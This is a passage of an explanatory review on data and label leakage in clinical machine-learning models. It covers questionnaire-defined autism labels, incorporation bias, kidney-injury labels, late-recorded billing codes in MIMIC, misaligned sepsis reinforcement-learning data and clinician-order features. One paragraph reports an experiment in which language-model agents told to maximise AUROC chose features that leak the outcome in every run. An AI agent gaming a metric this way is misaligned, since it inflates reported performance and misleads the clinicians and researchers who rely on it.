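| Without age group | 0.694 | −0.072 |
| Without age and age group | 0.536 | −0.230 |
| Toddlers only | 0.615 | −0.151 |
| Older groups only | 0.733 | −0.033 |

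Sex, jaundice and family history are almost useless without age. The drop to 0.694 is more surprising, because a decision tree could separate toddlers from the rest by splitting age at three years. The auditors interpret the age-group column as a marker of which dataset and questionnaire a row came from. They consider the two separate analyses more realistic estimates because the age range within each dataset is narrow. The toddlers' age range is narrow, but the other dataset runs from children to adults, and its age groups may also differ in how often they screen positive. The 0.733 may therefore still overstate how much demographics reveal about an individual.

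### Applying the three feature sets to other labels

The design works for any label whose rule the modeller knows. The modeller writes down the rule g, lists the columns that enter it, and adds every column computed from them, such as totals, subscores and risk categories. Cross-tabulating the rule's output against the label shows whether the rule holds exactly. The AQ-10 result is a reason to try neighbouring cut-offs before calling a rule approximate. The modeller then trains the same algorithms on the same folds with all the columns, with the explicit score removed, and with every input to the rule removed. This is an ablation in which the label's definition, not the trained model, determines which columns are removed.

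Comparing the first two feature sets shows whether deleting the score achieved anything. The last set shows how accurate the model is when it can no longer compute the label, but low accuracy there does not mean the disease is hard to predict. In the autism data, a demographics-only model still predicts a questionnaire result rather than a diagnosis. The auditors' procedure, CLEAR-RD, therefore ends with a written statement of what the label stands for and which clinical assessment would be needed to validate the model. For autism, they name the standard diagnostic criteria, structured interviews and observations, or a physician's confirmed diagnosis.

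### Incorporation bias

Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests have known about this problem for decades. They compare the test under study, called the index test, with a reference standard used to establish who has the disease. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many tests had proved worthless after promising early results. One reason was that researchers had not always interpreted the test and established the diagnosis independently of each other, which can make the test look better than it is.

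Incorporation bias occurs when the index test forms part of the reference standard. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that it raises both sensitivity and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. One of their examples is a study that reported how well troponin T, a blood protein, predicts major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised troponin T. Kohn and colleagues note in its defence that the study was mainly about a different substance.

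A label can also depend only partly on a feature. Kohn and colleagues discuss a heart failure study in which two cardiologists decided who had the condition after reading each patient's chart, including the chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, but Kohn and colleagues argue that this shows only that heart size weighed heavily in the cardiologists' decisions.

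In machine-learning terms, the index test is a feature and the reference standard is the label. The toddler dataset is an extreme case, because its reference standard consists entirely of the ten answers. Fitting a model makes the bias worse. A single answer would agree only moderately with the total, but a model that learns weights for all ten can reconstruct it.

Incorporation bias can also distort comparisons between tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviews 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood test for serious infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the comparison test, such as C-reactive protein, was also part of the reference standard, which favours that test over procalcitonin. The same thing can happen when researchers compare a new model with an established severity score that helped to define the outcome.

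Keeping the index test out of the reference standard can make the standard less accurate. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial of two kinds of bowel scan, explains that no single test can establish the extent of Crohn's disease, so a panel of experts has to judge from several sources. If the panel sees the scans under study, their accuracy will look too high, but without them the panel may misclassify patients. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of dental software, distinguishes a reference standard's independence from its accuracy. A three-dimensional scan that a dentist reads without seeing the ordinary X-ray is independent of it, but still misses about a tenth of the disease that tissue samples reveal. The review also accepts an expert's marks on the same X-ray as a reference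 if developers claim only that the software finds dark areas on X-rays. The marks become a problem when developers claim that it detects disease. By the same reasoning, developers could legitimately claim that a model trained on the Q-CHAT-10 answers reproduces a screening result.

### Replacing the label

Modellers usually deal with direct encoding by deleting the columns from which the label was computed, while diagnostic researchers look for a better reference standard. A better reference standard is more useful for the autism data, because few clinics need to predict a questionnaire score from a child's age and sex.

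Sollis and colleagues trained models on labels computed from a questionnaire and tested them against clinicians' diagnoses. They acknowledge that predicting a questionnaire's result from its own items is circular, but accept this because they want to shorten the questionnaire. If four questions give nearly the same result as ten, parents save time even if the ten-question version is imperfect. They trained one model on Thabtah's toddler data, which they describe as coming from New Zealand, and another on 506 toddlers from Saudi Arabia. Both datasets label children by whether they score above 3 on the questionnaire. They then reduced each model to four questions and tested it on 252 Polish toddlers, whom clinicians had diagnosed by interview, observation and judgement.

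| Model trained on | Screening label, other country | Clinicians' diagnosis, Poland |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand data, four questions | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Saudi data, four questions | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The AUROC barely changed when the models were transferred between two countries with the same kind of label, but it fell by about 0.1 when the label became a diagnosis. This suggests that changing the label matters more than changing the country, though the evidence is not conclusive because the Polish children came from specialist centres, the sample is small and the uncertainty is wide (±0.13 and ±0.11). A model trained directly on the Polish diagnoses reached an AUROC of 0.91.

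An AUROC of 0.85 is still well above chance, so the questions do contain information about autism. The threshold is a bigger problem. Sollis and colleagues had chosen a threshold of 0.3 on the Saudi data to catch more cases. At that threshold, the New Zealand model found 91% of the diagnosed children in Poland but also wrongly flagged half of the children without autism, compared with 29% in the Saudi data.

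### Creatinine as predictor and as label

Questionnaire answers are all collected at once, so each one is either part of the label's rule or not. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, is harder to handle because its rule uses the same measurement repeatedly. Doctors can diagnose it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* gives the criteria of KDIGO, an organisation that writes guidelines on kidney disease. A patient meets them if creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times a baseline from the last seven days, or if urine output falls below 0.5 ml per kilogram per hour. *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury in critically ill patients* requires the low urine output to last at least six hours.

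The table follows an invented patient. It omits urine output and uses the first value as the baseline. Each result is entered in the record two hours after the blood sample is taken.

| Sample taken (hour) | Result in record (hour) | Creatinine (mg/dL) | Rise from lowest value in previous 48 hours | Ratio to baseline | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.9 | | 1.00 | No |
| 24 | 26 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.11 | No |
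| 36 | 38 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.22 | No |
| 48 | 50 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.44 | Yes |
| 72 | 74 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.78 | Yes |

Suppose the model has to predict whether the patient will meet the criteria for the first time in the next 48 hours:

y(t) = 1 if the criteria are first met in the interval (t, t + 48]

At hour 40, the record contains the values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The rule can use all three, but the label still depends on the samples due at hours 48 and 72. The hour-48 sample decides the label, because its value of 1.3 is above the 1.2 needed to meet the criteria at that point. The earlier values are fair predictors because a doctor has them at hour 40, before the decisive value exists. They help by showing that the kidneys are getting worse and how close the patient already is to the cut-off.

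At hour 51, the record also contains 1.3. A model with the latest and lowest creatinine can now compute the label by subtracting one from the other, as ordinary hospital software could. If the developers keep this patient in the test data as a positive case because the criteria are still met at hour 72, the score includes an easy correct answer. They should drop each patient's rows from the moment the criteria are first met. Hour 49 is easy to get wrong because a table sorted by sample time includes the 1.3, while one sorted by storage time does not. If the features include the highest creatinine of the whole stay, 1.6, the model can compute the label at any hour, just as it can from the ten answers.

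The same value can be a predictor or part of the label, depending on the baseline. Suppose the patient also had a creatinine of 0.7 five days before admission. Against that baseline, the value of 1.1 at hour 36 is a ratio of 1.57, so the criteria are met 12 hours earlier. The 1.1 was a fair predictor at hour 40 under the original baseline, but under this one it completes the label. *Systematic review of externally validated machine learning models* compares three models whose creatinine-based labels use different baselines. One took the lowest value from the two weeks before admission where available, another the value at admission, and the third the most recent value before admission. Judging leakage therefore requires the exact definition of the label as well as the list of features. Urine output, for example, is an ordinary predictor in studies that define the injury by creatinine alone,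 but can leak the label in studies that also define it by urine output.

*Usability of machine learning algorithms based on electronic health records* (2025) uses a still broader definition. To catch injuries that began before admission, it also counts a large fall in creatinine from the pre-hospital baseline. A patient whose creatinine was 1.6 before admission and 0.9 on the fourth day counts as a case. A high baseline can predict this label because a high value has further to fall.

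Developers can keep the value that determines the label out of the features by leaving a gap before the event. *Federated machine learning for predicting acute kidney injury*, a Taiwanese study, uses features from a six-hour window that starts 24 hours before the injury. For the patient in the table, that window covers hours 24 to 30 and contains only the value of 1.0. However, a ward using the model could not choose the window this way, because the injury would not have happened yet. Scoring every patient at fixed hours would be a more realistic test.

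*Machine learning model for early prediction of acute kidney injury*, which covers 16,863 patients in children's intensive care, uses the rate of change of creatinine as a predictor. This is almost the same quantity to which the labelling rule applies its cut-off. Using it is legitimate as long as the patient has not yet met the criteria, but the model needs to be compared with a simple ranking of patients by how far their creatinine has already risen. If that ranking gives nearly the same AUROC, the model has learned little beyond the distance to the cut-off.

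A prediction made without leakage may still come late for the patient. *A Machine Learning Algorithm Predicting Acute Kidney Injury* points out that kidney function usually declines before creatinine or urine output changes. An alarm at hour 40 comes ten hours before the laboratory result that confirms the diagnosis, but the injury may already have begun. Predicting the label instead of the injury is similar to classifying chronic kidney disease instead of predicting it early, except that the definition of acute kidney injury causes the delay.

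## Features recorded after the outcome

In the kidney example, a blood test result appeared in the record two hours after the sample was taken. Other entries are added days after the events they describe, and some have no timestamp of their own. Anyone building a table from finished records sees all these entries together and has to work out which ones a doctor could have seen when the prediction was due.

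### Event time, charting time and storage time

One entry can have three different times. Event time is when the event happened, such as when a nurse measured a blood pressure. Charting time is the time that staff or a device recorded for the entry, and storage time is when the entry reached the database. The table shows four invented entries for patient A, who died on the ninth day.

| Entry | Event time | Charting time | Storage time |
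|---|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure of 84 | Hour 5 | Hour 6 | Hour 8 |
| Lactate of 4.6 | Hour 11 | Hour 11 | Hour 13 |
| Report on a chest X-ray | Hour 22 | Hour 22 | Hour 29 |
| Palliative care code | Day 5 | Hour 0, copied from the admission | Day 14 |

All four entries were charted in the first 24 hours, but the ward had only the first two at hour 24. Filtering by storage time keeps those two and excludes the others.

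Charting times are often approximate. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025), a practical guide, explains that a time stamp may show when staff carried out a task, when it was due, or when they recorded it. If many stamps fall exactly on the hour, such as 08:00 or 23:00, they probably do not show when staff made the entry. The guide recommends moving such entries to the end of the nursing shift. *EHRSHOT* (2023), a benchmark built from Stanford's hospital records, similarly moves everything stamped midnight to 11:59 p.m. on the same date. Both rules exclude some information that staff already had at prediction time, but they keep out information that came later.

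How much the choice of time matters depends on what the model reads. A radiology report can state the diagnosis, so a model that reads one before the ward has it gains an unfair advantage. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of intensive-care records that receives each note's type but not its text, so it has less to gain from seeing a note early.

Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to use storage time rather than guess when information became available. *MultiCardioNet*, a model of cardiovascular deterioration in intensive care, follows this approach for radiology reports. Its developers left out discharge summaries because doctors write them after the stay and describe its complications and outcome.

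### Predicting death from billing codes

Diagnosis codes in MIMIC have no timestamps, so storage time is no help with them. This is why Ramadan and colleagues chose them for the experiment in which codes from the same admission predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of up to 0.976. The data covered 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and 8,417 admissions ended in death. (The paper's abstract gives 8,573 deaths, a difference too small to affect the conclusions.) American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, so the team converted the ICD-10 codes to ICD-9 before training.

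The logistic regression gives each code an odds ratio, the factor by which the code multiplies the estimated odds of death if the other codes stay the same. The table lists some of the 20 highest.

| Diagnosis code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29–5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160–302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13–948 |
| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83–116 |
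| Transient visual loss | 96 | 46–203 |
| Ruptured abdominal aneurysm | 31 | 15–65 |

An odds ratio of 98 turns a risk of 1% into about 50%. The intervals for brain death and for haemorrhage with deep coma are very wide, probably because few patients had these codes. Cardiac arrest and palliative care have much narrower intervals, so they probably did more to raise the AUROC. The feature rankings from the tree-based models are consistent with this. In the random forest, palliative care ranked first and "do not resuscitate" status second. In XGBoost, "do not resuscitate" ranked first, followed by acute respiratory failure, cardiac arrest and palliative care.

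Ramadan and colleagues see two problems in these lists. Every code is assigned too late to use for prediction. Some codes, such as brain death, also describe events so close to death that they would be of little use even if coders assigned them immediately, because clinicians would already know that the patient was likely to die.

A diagnosis code can also leak the outcome without describing anything serious. XGBoost ranked the code for a superficial injury to the cornea 17th. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor complaints when a patient is stable, so the code may have indicated a low risk of death. If they are right, deleting the obviously fatal diagnoses would not make the remaining codes safe to use, because coders assigned all of them with knowledge of the whole stay.

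### The same admissions, dated two ways

Ramadan and colleagues' AUROC measures how much the codes reveal about death. It does not measure how much the codes inflate the score of an otherwise sound model, because the study did not train a comparison model on what was known early in the stay. *EHR2Trace* (2026) comes closer to measuring that inflation. It used 131,007 MIMIC-IV patients and changed only the rule for dating information, keeping the outcome, split and model type fixed. Under the backdated rule, every diagnosis from the admission counted as known from the moment the patient arrived. Under the filtered rule, the model received only what was available by the prediction time. The table gives the results at six hours.

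| Training records | Test records | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Backdated | Backdated | 0.965 |
| Backdated | Filtered | 0.642 |
| Filtered | Filtered | 0.829 |

A researcher who backdated the diagnoses would report 0.965, but the hospital would get a model that scores 0.642. A model trained on filtered records would have scored 0.829, so the leak during training lowered the score by about 0.19 (95% interval 0.161 to 0.215). The invented example of age and palliative care showed how this happens.

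The AUROC does not always reveal a leak this clearly. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) predicted death in hospital for 430,731 MIMIC-IV admissions, with and without procedures, length of stay and laboratory results from after the first 24 hours. These late features raised the AUROC by only 0.07 but the AUPRC by 0.38. The AUROC has little room to rise when the model is already good without the leak, but the AUPRC can still rise a lot if deaths are rare, because a leak puts many of them at the top of the ranking. In the earlier example of 10,000 admissions, 38% of the patients with the palliative care code died, compared with 2% overall. A leak that seems minor by AUROC may therefore account for most of a model's apparent ability to identify the patients who will die.

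### How many studies use same-admission codes

Ramadan and colleagues also looked for the practice in published work. In November 2024 they searched Google Scholar for prediction studies that used MIMIC-III or MIMIC-IV, sorted the results by citations per year, and read down the list until they had 50 for each database. Of the 100 studies, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of those 92 (40.2%) used ICD codes from that admission as features. The documentation for both databases warns against this.

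The figure describes much-cited studies, which may differ from the rest of the literature. The review also recorded only whether each study used the codes, not how much its results depended on them. A model with a column for diabetes counts the same as one with a column for cardiac arrest, although removing the diabetes column may barely affect performance. So the review shows that the practice is common, but not that 40% of these studies reported badly inflated results.

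Ramadan and colleagues state that their findings cover only MIMIC, and other hospitals may code differently. They suspect that the problem is at least as common in private hospital data, which usually have poorer documentation, but they could not test this. ACDIS's *Use of diagnostic codes in AI prediction models can inflate performance levels*, a news item for hospital documentation specialists, accepts the findings and calls for closer work between clinicians, coders and data scientists.

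### Present-on-admission flags and earlier codes

Some datasets include a present-on-admission flag, which shows whether the patient already had each diagnosed condition on arrival. Keeping only diagnoses flagged as present removes complications that began during the stay. Ramadan and colleagues argue that this is not enough to prevent leakage, because American rules tell coders to assign the flag after they have assigned the diagnosis codes. The flag records when the condition began, as judged after discharge, not when anyone knew about it.

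In their example, a patient arrives with unspecified abdominal pain, is later diagnosed with appendicitis, develops septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. The present-on-admission flag would exclude a cardiac arrest on the fourth day. It would not exclude the appendicitis, because the patient had it on arrival, even though the record at that point contained only abdominal pain.

Bao and colleagues take the opposite position in their second dataset, which covers 1.79 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals. They treat flagged diagnoses as available at admission and count only unflagged secondary diagnoses, procedures and length of stay as leaks. Removing these leaks cut one model's AUPRC from 0.28 to 0.14. By Ramadan and colleagues' reasoning, even 0.14 may be too high, since some of the remaining diagnoses may have come from tests later in the stay. Bao and colleagues acknowledge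 that clinical experts have not yet checked their availability rules. Comparing flagged codes with what doctors had written by the end of the first day would help settle the dispute.

Ramadan and colleagues consider codes from earlier admissions safer, provided nobody edited them afterwards, for instance during a dispute with an insurer. Chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension usually carry over from one visit to the next, so a doctor can be assumed to know about them. But if a patient returns two days after discharge, the codes from the first stay may not be finished. The other option is a problem list, the running list of diagnoses that doctors keep during care, provided each item has a time stamp. MIMIC does not include a problem list.

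Using earlier codes also requires linking each one to the right admission. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray* (2026) examined a released table that combines chest X-rays with MIMIC records and labels each image with eight diagnoses. Each patient's labels came from a single admission, the last one listed in the file, and the file was not in date order. As a result, 36.0% of images had labels from their own admission, 31.9% from an earlier one and 32.0% from a later one. Applying the same labelling rule to each image's own admission changed at least one label for 36.8% of images.

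For 99.99% of patients, the age in the table matched their age at that same admission, so the other clinical values probably came from it too. If so, for about a third of the images, a model would combine an X-ray with measurements from a future hospital stay and learn to predict that stay's diagnoses. Randomly splitting patients into training and test sets could not expose this fault either.

### Models pretrained on whole records

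A newer type of model is trained on complete patient histories before anyone chooses an outcome for it to predict. It processes a record as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes words, so every diagnosis code needs a position in the sequence. If the codes for a hospital stay are placed at its start, they give the model a summary of what happens later in the stay.

Several recent models and benchmarks have dealt with this. EHRSHOT moves billing codes to the end of the visit. Lyu and colleagues, who trained their model on the records of 127,332 intensive-care patients in Massachusetts, place each stay's diagnoses at the time of discharge and give the model only the problem-list entries that predate admission. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), which predicts death in intensive care from the first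 48 hours, drops MIMIC's diagnosis codes because nobody can verify when they became available. These examples do not establish that the whole field has stopped using same-admission codes, and the EHR2Trace results show how much a model can lose if a data-conversion program stamps them with the admission time.

### Lengths of stay and last notes

Columns other than diagnosis codes can also reveal how a stay ended. An earlier version of the event-graph model used the total length of each intensive care stay as an input, but nobody knows that length until the patient leaves. Longer stays were associated with death, so the feature leaked information about the outcome. The researchers found the error in their own audit, removed the feature and replaced all their earlier results.

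A duration can leak the outcome even if it also reflects a real risk. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* rated 12 of 13 reports at high risk of bias because of their predictors, mainly because models meant for use around admission or catheter insertion used information that only became available later. Seven final models included the number of days the patient had a catheter. In one study, this was 21 days for patients with an infection and 7 for the others, and in another the feature had an odds ratio of 4.78. More days with a catheter give an infection more chance to develop, but infected patients may also keep the catheter longer because they are ill. The total number of days mixes these two effects. A model that runs every day could legitimately use the number of days so far.

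Clinical notes from the last days of a stay can also leak the outcome. *From Sentiment to Signal* notes that language about comfort care, family meetings or bereavement support describes a decision that doctors have already made, so a model that detects this language is not predicting death. It recommends checking that each note predates the prediction and reporting results with the final 24 and 48 hours of each admission left out. However, like the kidney study's window, which ended a fixed time before the injury, this exclusion counts back from an event whose time nobody knows in advance. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) instead treats a model's score on the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay as the valid result, and marks scores on the full stay as inflated by events such as comfort-care orders.

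A comfort care order already in the record at prediction time differs from a feature recorded after the outcome, because it could be available to the model in actual use. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) separates such records of clinicians' decisions from discharge codes, late notes and unreported results, which it classes as leakage.

Software that chooses features automatically is likely to select columns filled in late, because they improve the score. Bao and colleagues gave language-model agents an invented hospital dataset and told them to maximise the AUROC, without specifying a prediction time. Agents based on GPT-6-astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash each chose leaking features in all ten runs. When also told to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later, they did so in none. A Claude model chose no leaking features in either condition. This small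 experiment suggests that stating the prediction time matters for automated modelling too.

### Sepsis treatment and the shifted row

The same mistake occurs in research on algorithms that learn how to treat patients, even when every measurement has a correct time stamp. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Several groups have tried to learn better dosing from past records through reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm looks for the actions that lead to the best eventual outcome. The algorithm needs each patient's history as a series of steps, each with a state (the patient's condition) and an action (the treatment).

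Hospital measurements arrive at irregular times, so researchers divide the stay into windows, usually of four hours. Each row of the data summarises one window, with measurements and doses in separate columns. The simplest way to build a step is to read the state and the action from the same row, but the state then includes measurements that nurses took after the treatment had started.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use a different pairing. If window k runs from t_k to t_(k+1), then:

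state k = measurements up to t_(k+1)

action k = treatment given between t_(k+1) and t_(k+2)

The action comes from the next row, so every measurement in the state precedes the treatment. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) is about the effects of getting this alignment wrong.

The error can change a conclusion about treatment, as in this invented example. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same low blood pressure at the start of a window, and doctors give a random half of them a vasopressor. Blood pressure recovers in 80% of treated patients and 20% of the others. Of the patients whose pressure recovers, 90% survive, compared with 50% of those whose pressure does not.

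| | Pressure recovers: survivors | Pressure stays low: survivors | All: survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 360 of 400 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 410 of 500 (82%) |
| No vasopressor | 90 of 100 (90%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |

With the correct alignment, all 1,000 patients are in the same state, and the drug raises survival from 58% to 82%. With the misaligned version, the state already contains the blood pressure at the end of the window, so the algorithm compares treated and untreated patients who had the same outcome for blood pressure. Survival is 90% in both groups when pressure recovered and 50% in both when it stayed low, so the drug appears to have no effect. The algorithm may also attribute the rise in pressure to the dose in the previous row, because the rise appears as a change from that row to the current one.

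The size of the error depends on the length of the window. Of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 11 used four-hour steps, one of them alongside one-hour steps. When state and action come from the same four-hour row, the state can include nearly four hours of the patient's response to treatment. Even with the correct alignment, if a patient's blood pressure collapses an hour into a window and doctors respond at once, the state for that decision does not include the collapse. Shorter windows reduce this problem, and Sun and Tang found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable overall performance in one of the two training set-ups they tried.

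A retrospective test is unlikely to reveal a misaligned table if the test patients' data went through the same processing. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial, reports the same problem with a related fault, forcing irregular treatment decisions into a fixed schedule. The resulting models coped badly with unpredictable timing, and standard evaluation on data with the same schedule could not detect this.

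### Phone calls and sales figures

Features recorded after the outcome are just as easy to find outside medicine. The Bank Marketing dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository covers telephone campaigns in which a Portuguese bank offered customers a term deposit, and the label is whether the customer subscribed. One column gives the length of the last call in seconds. The bank learns this length only when the call ends, and by then it also knows the customer's answer. A call of zero seconds always means "no". The dataset's documentation advises using the column only for benchmark comparisons and leaving it out of any realistic model.

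Call duration poses a similar problem to the number of days with a catheter. Interested customers stay on the line to hear the terms, so a long call is partly a result of the customer's interest. A bank deciding whom to call doesn't yet have a duration for anyone. The catheter total can be replaced with a count of days so far, but the duration so far is useful only if the bank wants predictions during the call.

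Sales forecasts can leak through a calculation. *Controlling Leaks*, an article from the training company Statistics.com, describes a project to forecast sales of a retail category that was supervised by Mike Thurber of its parent company, Elder Research. One feature was the year-over-year growth in the category's share of sales. That growth depends on this year's sales, the quantity the model was meant to forecast:

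category sales this year = growth in share × last year's share × total sales this year

If the category had 10% of sales last year, its share grew by a factor of 1.2, and total sales this year are 50 million, then category sales this year are 6 million. A model that has the growth figure needs only a rough estimate of total sales to predict category sales closely.

The article also describes a market model that John Elder, the firm's founder, investigated. It forecast the direction of price movements with 70% accuracy, but Elder found that it was just a three-day average centred on today, which includes tomorrow's price. If yesterday's price was 100, today's is 102 and the average is 102, then tomorrow's price must be 3 × 102 − 100 − 102 = 104. Elder noted that dropping yesterday from the average would have made the model right every time, because the average of today's and tomorrow's prices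 is above today's only when tomorrow's is higher. A trailing average of today's price and the previous two days' prices avoids the leak.

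## Treatments and tests that reveal what clinicians already suspect

Filtering by storage time removes every value stored too late, but it keeps an antibiotic order that a doctor entered an hour before the prediction. Because the doctor already suspected an infection, the order can reveal much of the outcome that the model has to predict.

### From suspicion to order to label

Clinician-driven features record what staff ordered or gave, such as a blood culture, an antibiotic or a bed with a heart monitor. The table shows an invented patient who develops sepsis on the second day in hospital.

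| Hour | What happens | What the record gains |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Blood pressure starts to fall | A reading of 104 |
| 31 | A doctor examines the patient and suspects an infection | Nothing |
| 32 | The doctor orders a lactate test, blood cultures and an antibiotic | Three orders |
| 34 | Blood results show failing kidneys, which completes the formal criteria for sepsis | A creatinine value |

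The label carries the time of hour 34. At hour 33, a model with a column for antibiotic orders can assign this patient a high risk, and a researcher would count that as a correct prediction made an hour early. Every feature meets the no-time-machine requirement. Let t_s be the time of the doctor's suspicion, t_o the time of the first order and t_y the time of the label:

t_s ≤ t_o ≤ t_y

A score produced between t_o and t_y comes before the label but after the doctor has acted. A warning must come before t_s to tell the doctor something new. Hospitals do not record when a doctor became suspicious, so researchers who test for this kind of leak use t_o instead. This slightly favours the model, because a doctor usually suspects an illness some time before ordering anything.

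Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, describe clinical care as a cycle in which the patient's condition changes the doctor's beliefs, the beliefs lead to actions, and the actions change the patient's condition. They distinguish the order for a test, which reflects a decision, from its result, which reflects the patient's body. Only unusual orders are informative, since a blood test that every patient gets each morning shows nothing about what the doctor thinks. They cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour had lower three-year survival, on average, than patients with an abnormal count. A clinician was worried enough to order the test in the middle of the night, and that predicted survival better than the count did.

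The distinction matters most when the doctor's suspicion turns out to be wrong. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but a model that has learned from orders may still give the patient a high risk score. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that the doctor may then order more tests to find out why the score is high, which would change the data the model depends on.

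### What a list of charges gives away

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on hospital charges to find out how well clinicians' actions alone can predict outcomes. A charge shows that a test or drug was provided, but not what the test found. A doctor could guess that one patient had a heart attack just from the first day's charges, which include two troponin tests, two other heart enzyme tests, aspirin, heparin and a room with heart monitoring.

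The data covered 42.9 million stays of more than one day at 973 American hospitals. The model with the most inputs used demographics, facts known at admission (such as whether it was an emergency) and charges from the first calendar day. The team compared its AUROC with that of published models trained on complete records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | Charges model | Full-record models |
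|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of about a week or longer | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The charges model had some disadvantages compared with the full-record models. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges, whereas the full-record models had 24 hours of data for everyone. The team trained its models in under a day on a few processors, while the full-record models took more than 200,000 processor-hours.

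These results are weaker evidence about the full-record models. Those models used data from 216,221 patients at two hospitals, so the two columns describe different people. A very ill patient has both abnormal measurements and many orders, so either source can predict death without the other. The similar AUROCs therefore do not prove that the full-record models relied on orders. Retraining those models without the orders would have tested that directly. Models using only demographic and admission details achieved most of the performance, so clinicians' first-day actions added less than the table may suggest.

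The figures are more useful as a minimum standard. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model should beat them before its developers claim it can guide decisions about individual patients. Beating them would still not be enough to support that claim, because a model could exceed 0.89 by making better use of the same orders, for example by learning their exact timing.

The team also trained a model only on heart attack patients, and it predicted their outcomes better than the general model did. They suggest that the same order can mean different things for different illnesses, so a model that infers doctors' thinking from their orders works best once a diagnosis has narrowed the possibilities.

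### Blood-pressure drugs in a hypertension model

Months can also pass between a clinician's suspicion and the recorded label. In *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018) used the records of almost everyone in Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of hypertension in the following year. They trained on 823,627 people, with features from 2013 and diagnoses from 2014, and tested on 680,810 people, with features from 2014 and diagnoses from 2015. They excluded anyone who already had a diagnosis code for hypertension. The AUROC was 0.917 on the training group and 0.870 on the test group, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier hypertension models.

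Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos objected to this study. Of the 169 features in its final model, 98 were prescriptions. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found in the appendix's feature ranking that five of the top six were common blood-pressure drugs: lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan. The main text instead emphasised diabetes, other chronic diseases and mental illness.

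A likely explanation is that some of these people already had hypertension, and their doctors had prescribed a drug for it before any diagnosis code reached the state's network. When a later visit produced the code, the study counted a new case. For these people, the model predicted when an existing diagnosis would be recorded.

A prescription is available when the model runs, unlike a diagnosis code assigned after discharge. Ye and colleagues reported that their model was already in use in Maine. Its AUROC need not have fallen there, because the drug columns would have been filled in too. But they wanted to find people at high risk so that lifestyle changes or early treatment could prevent hypertension. The model placed 41,329 people in its highest risk group, and 21,050 of them received the diagnosis within a year. It was too late to prevent hypertension in anyone in that group who was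 already taking tablets for it.

The objection does not show how many people that was. Some of the drugs also treat heart failure, and someone who takes lisinopril for that reason may develop hypertension later. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked Ye's team to report a new AUROC without the leak, which they could not calculate themselves. To illustrate how large a leak's effect can be, they used Mexican covid-19 data to predict admission to intensive care. Removing a column for mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after admission, lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the precision from 0.49 to 0.17.

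Deleting the drug columns would only partly fix the hypertension model. People with unrecorded hypertension would still count as new cases, and the model could still pick them out by other signs, such as frequent clinic visits. Removing everyone who took a blood-pressure drug during the feature year would be more thorough, but it would also remove some people who took the drug for another reason. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* started from 13,519 men without hypertension and predicted who would receive blood-pressure drugs over the next ten years, with an AUROC of 0.77. Its population and time span differ too much from Ye's to estimate what Ye's AUROC would be without leakage, but 0.77 falls within the range of the earlier models.

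### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-studied case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems released in 2018. Epic sells EHR software to many American hospitals. The first version of the model is a logistic regression that calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 to 20 minutes. Hospitals choose a threshold, usually between 5 and 8, above which the software alerts staff.

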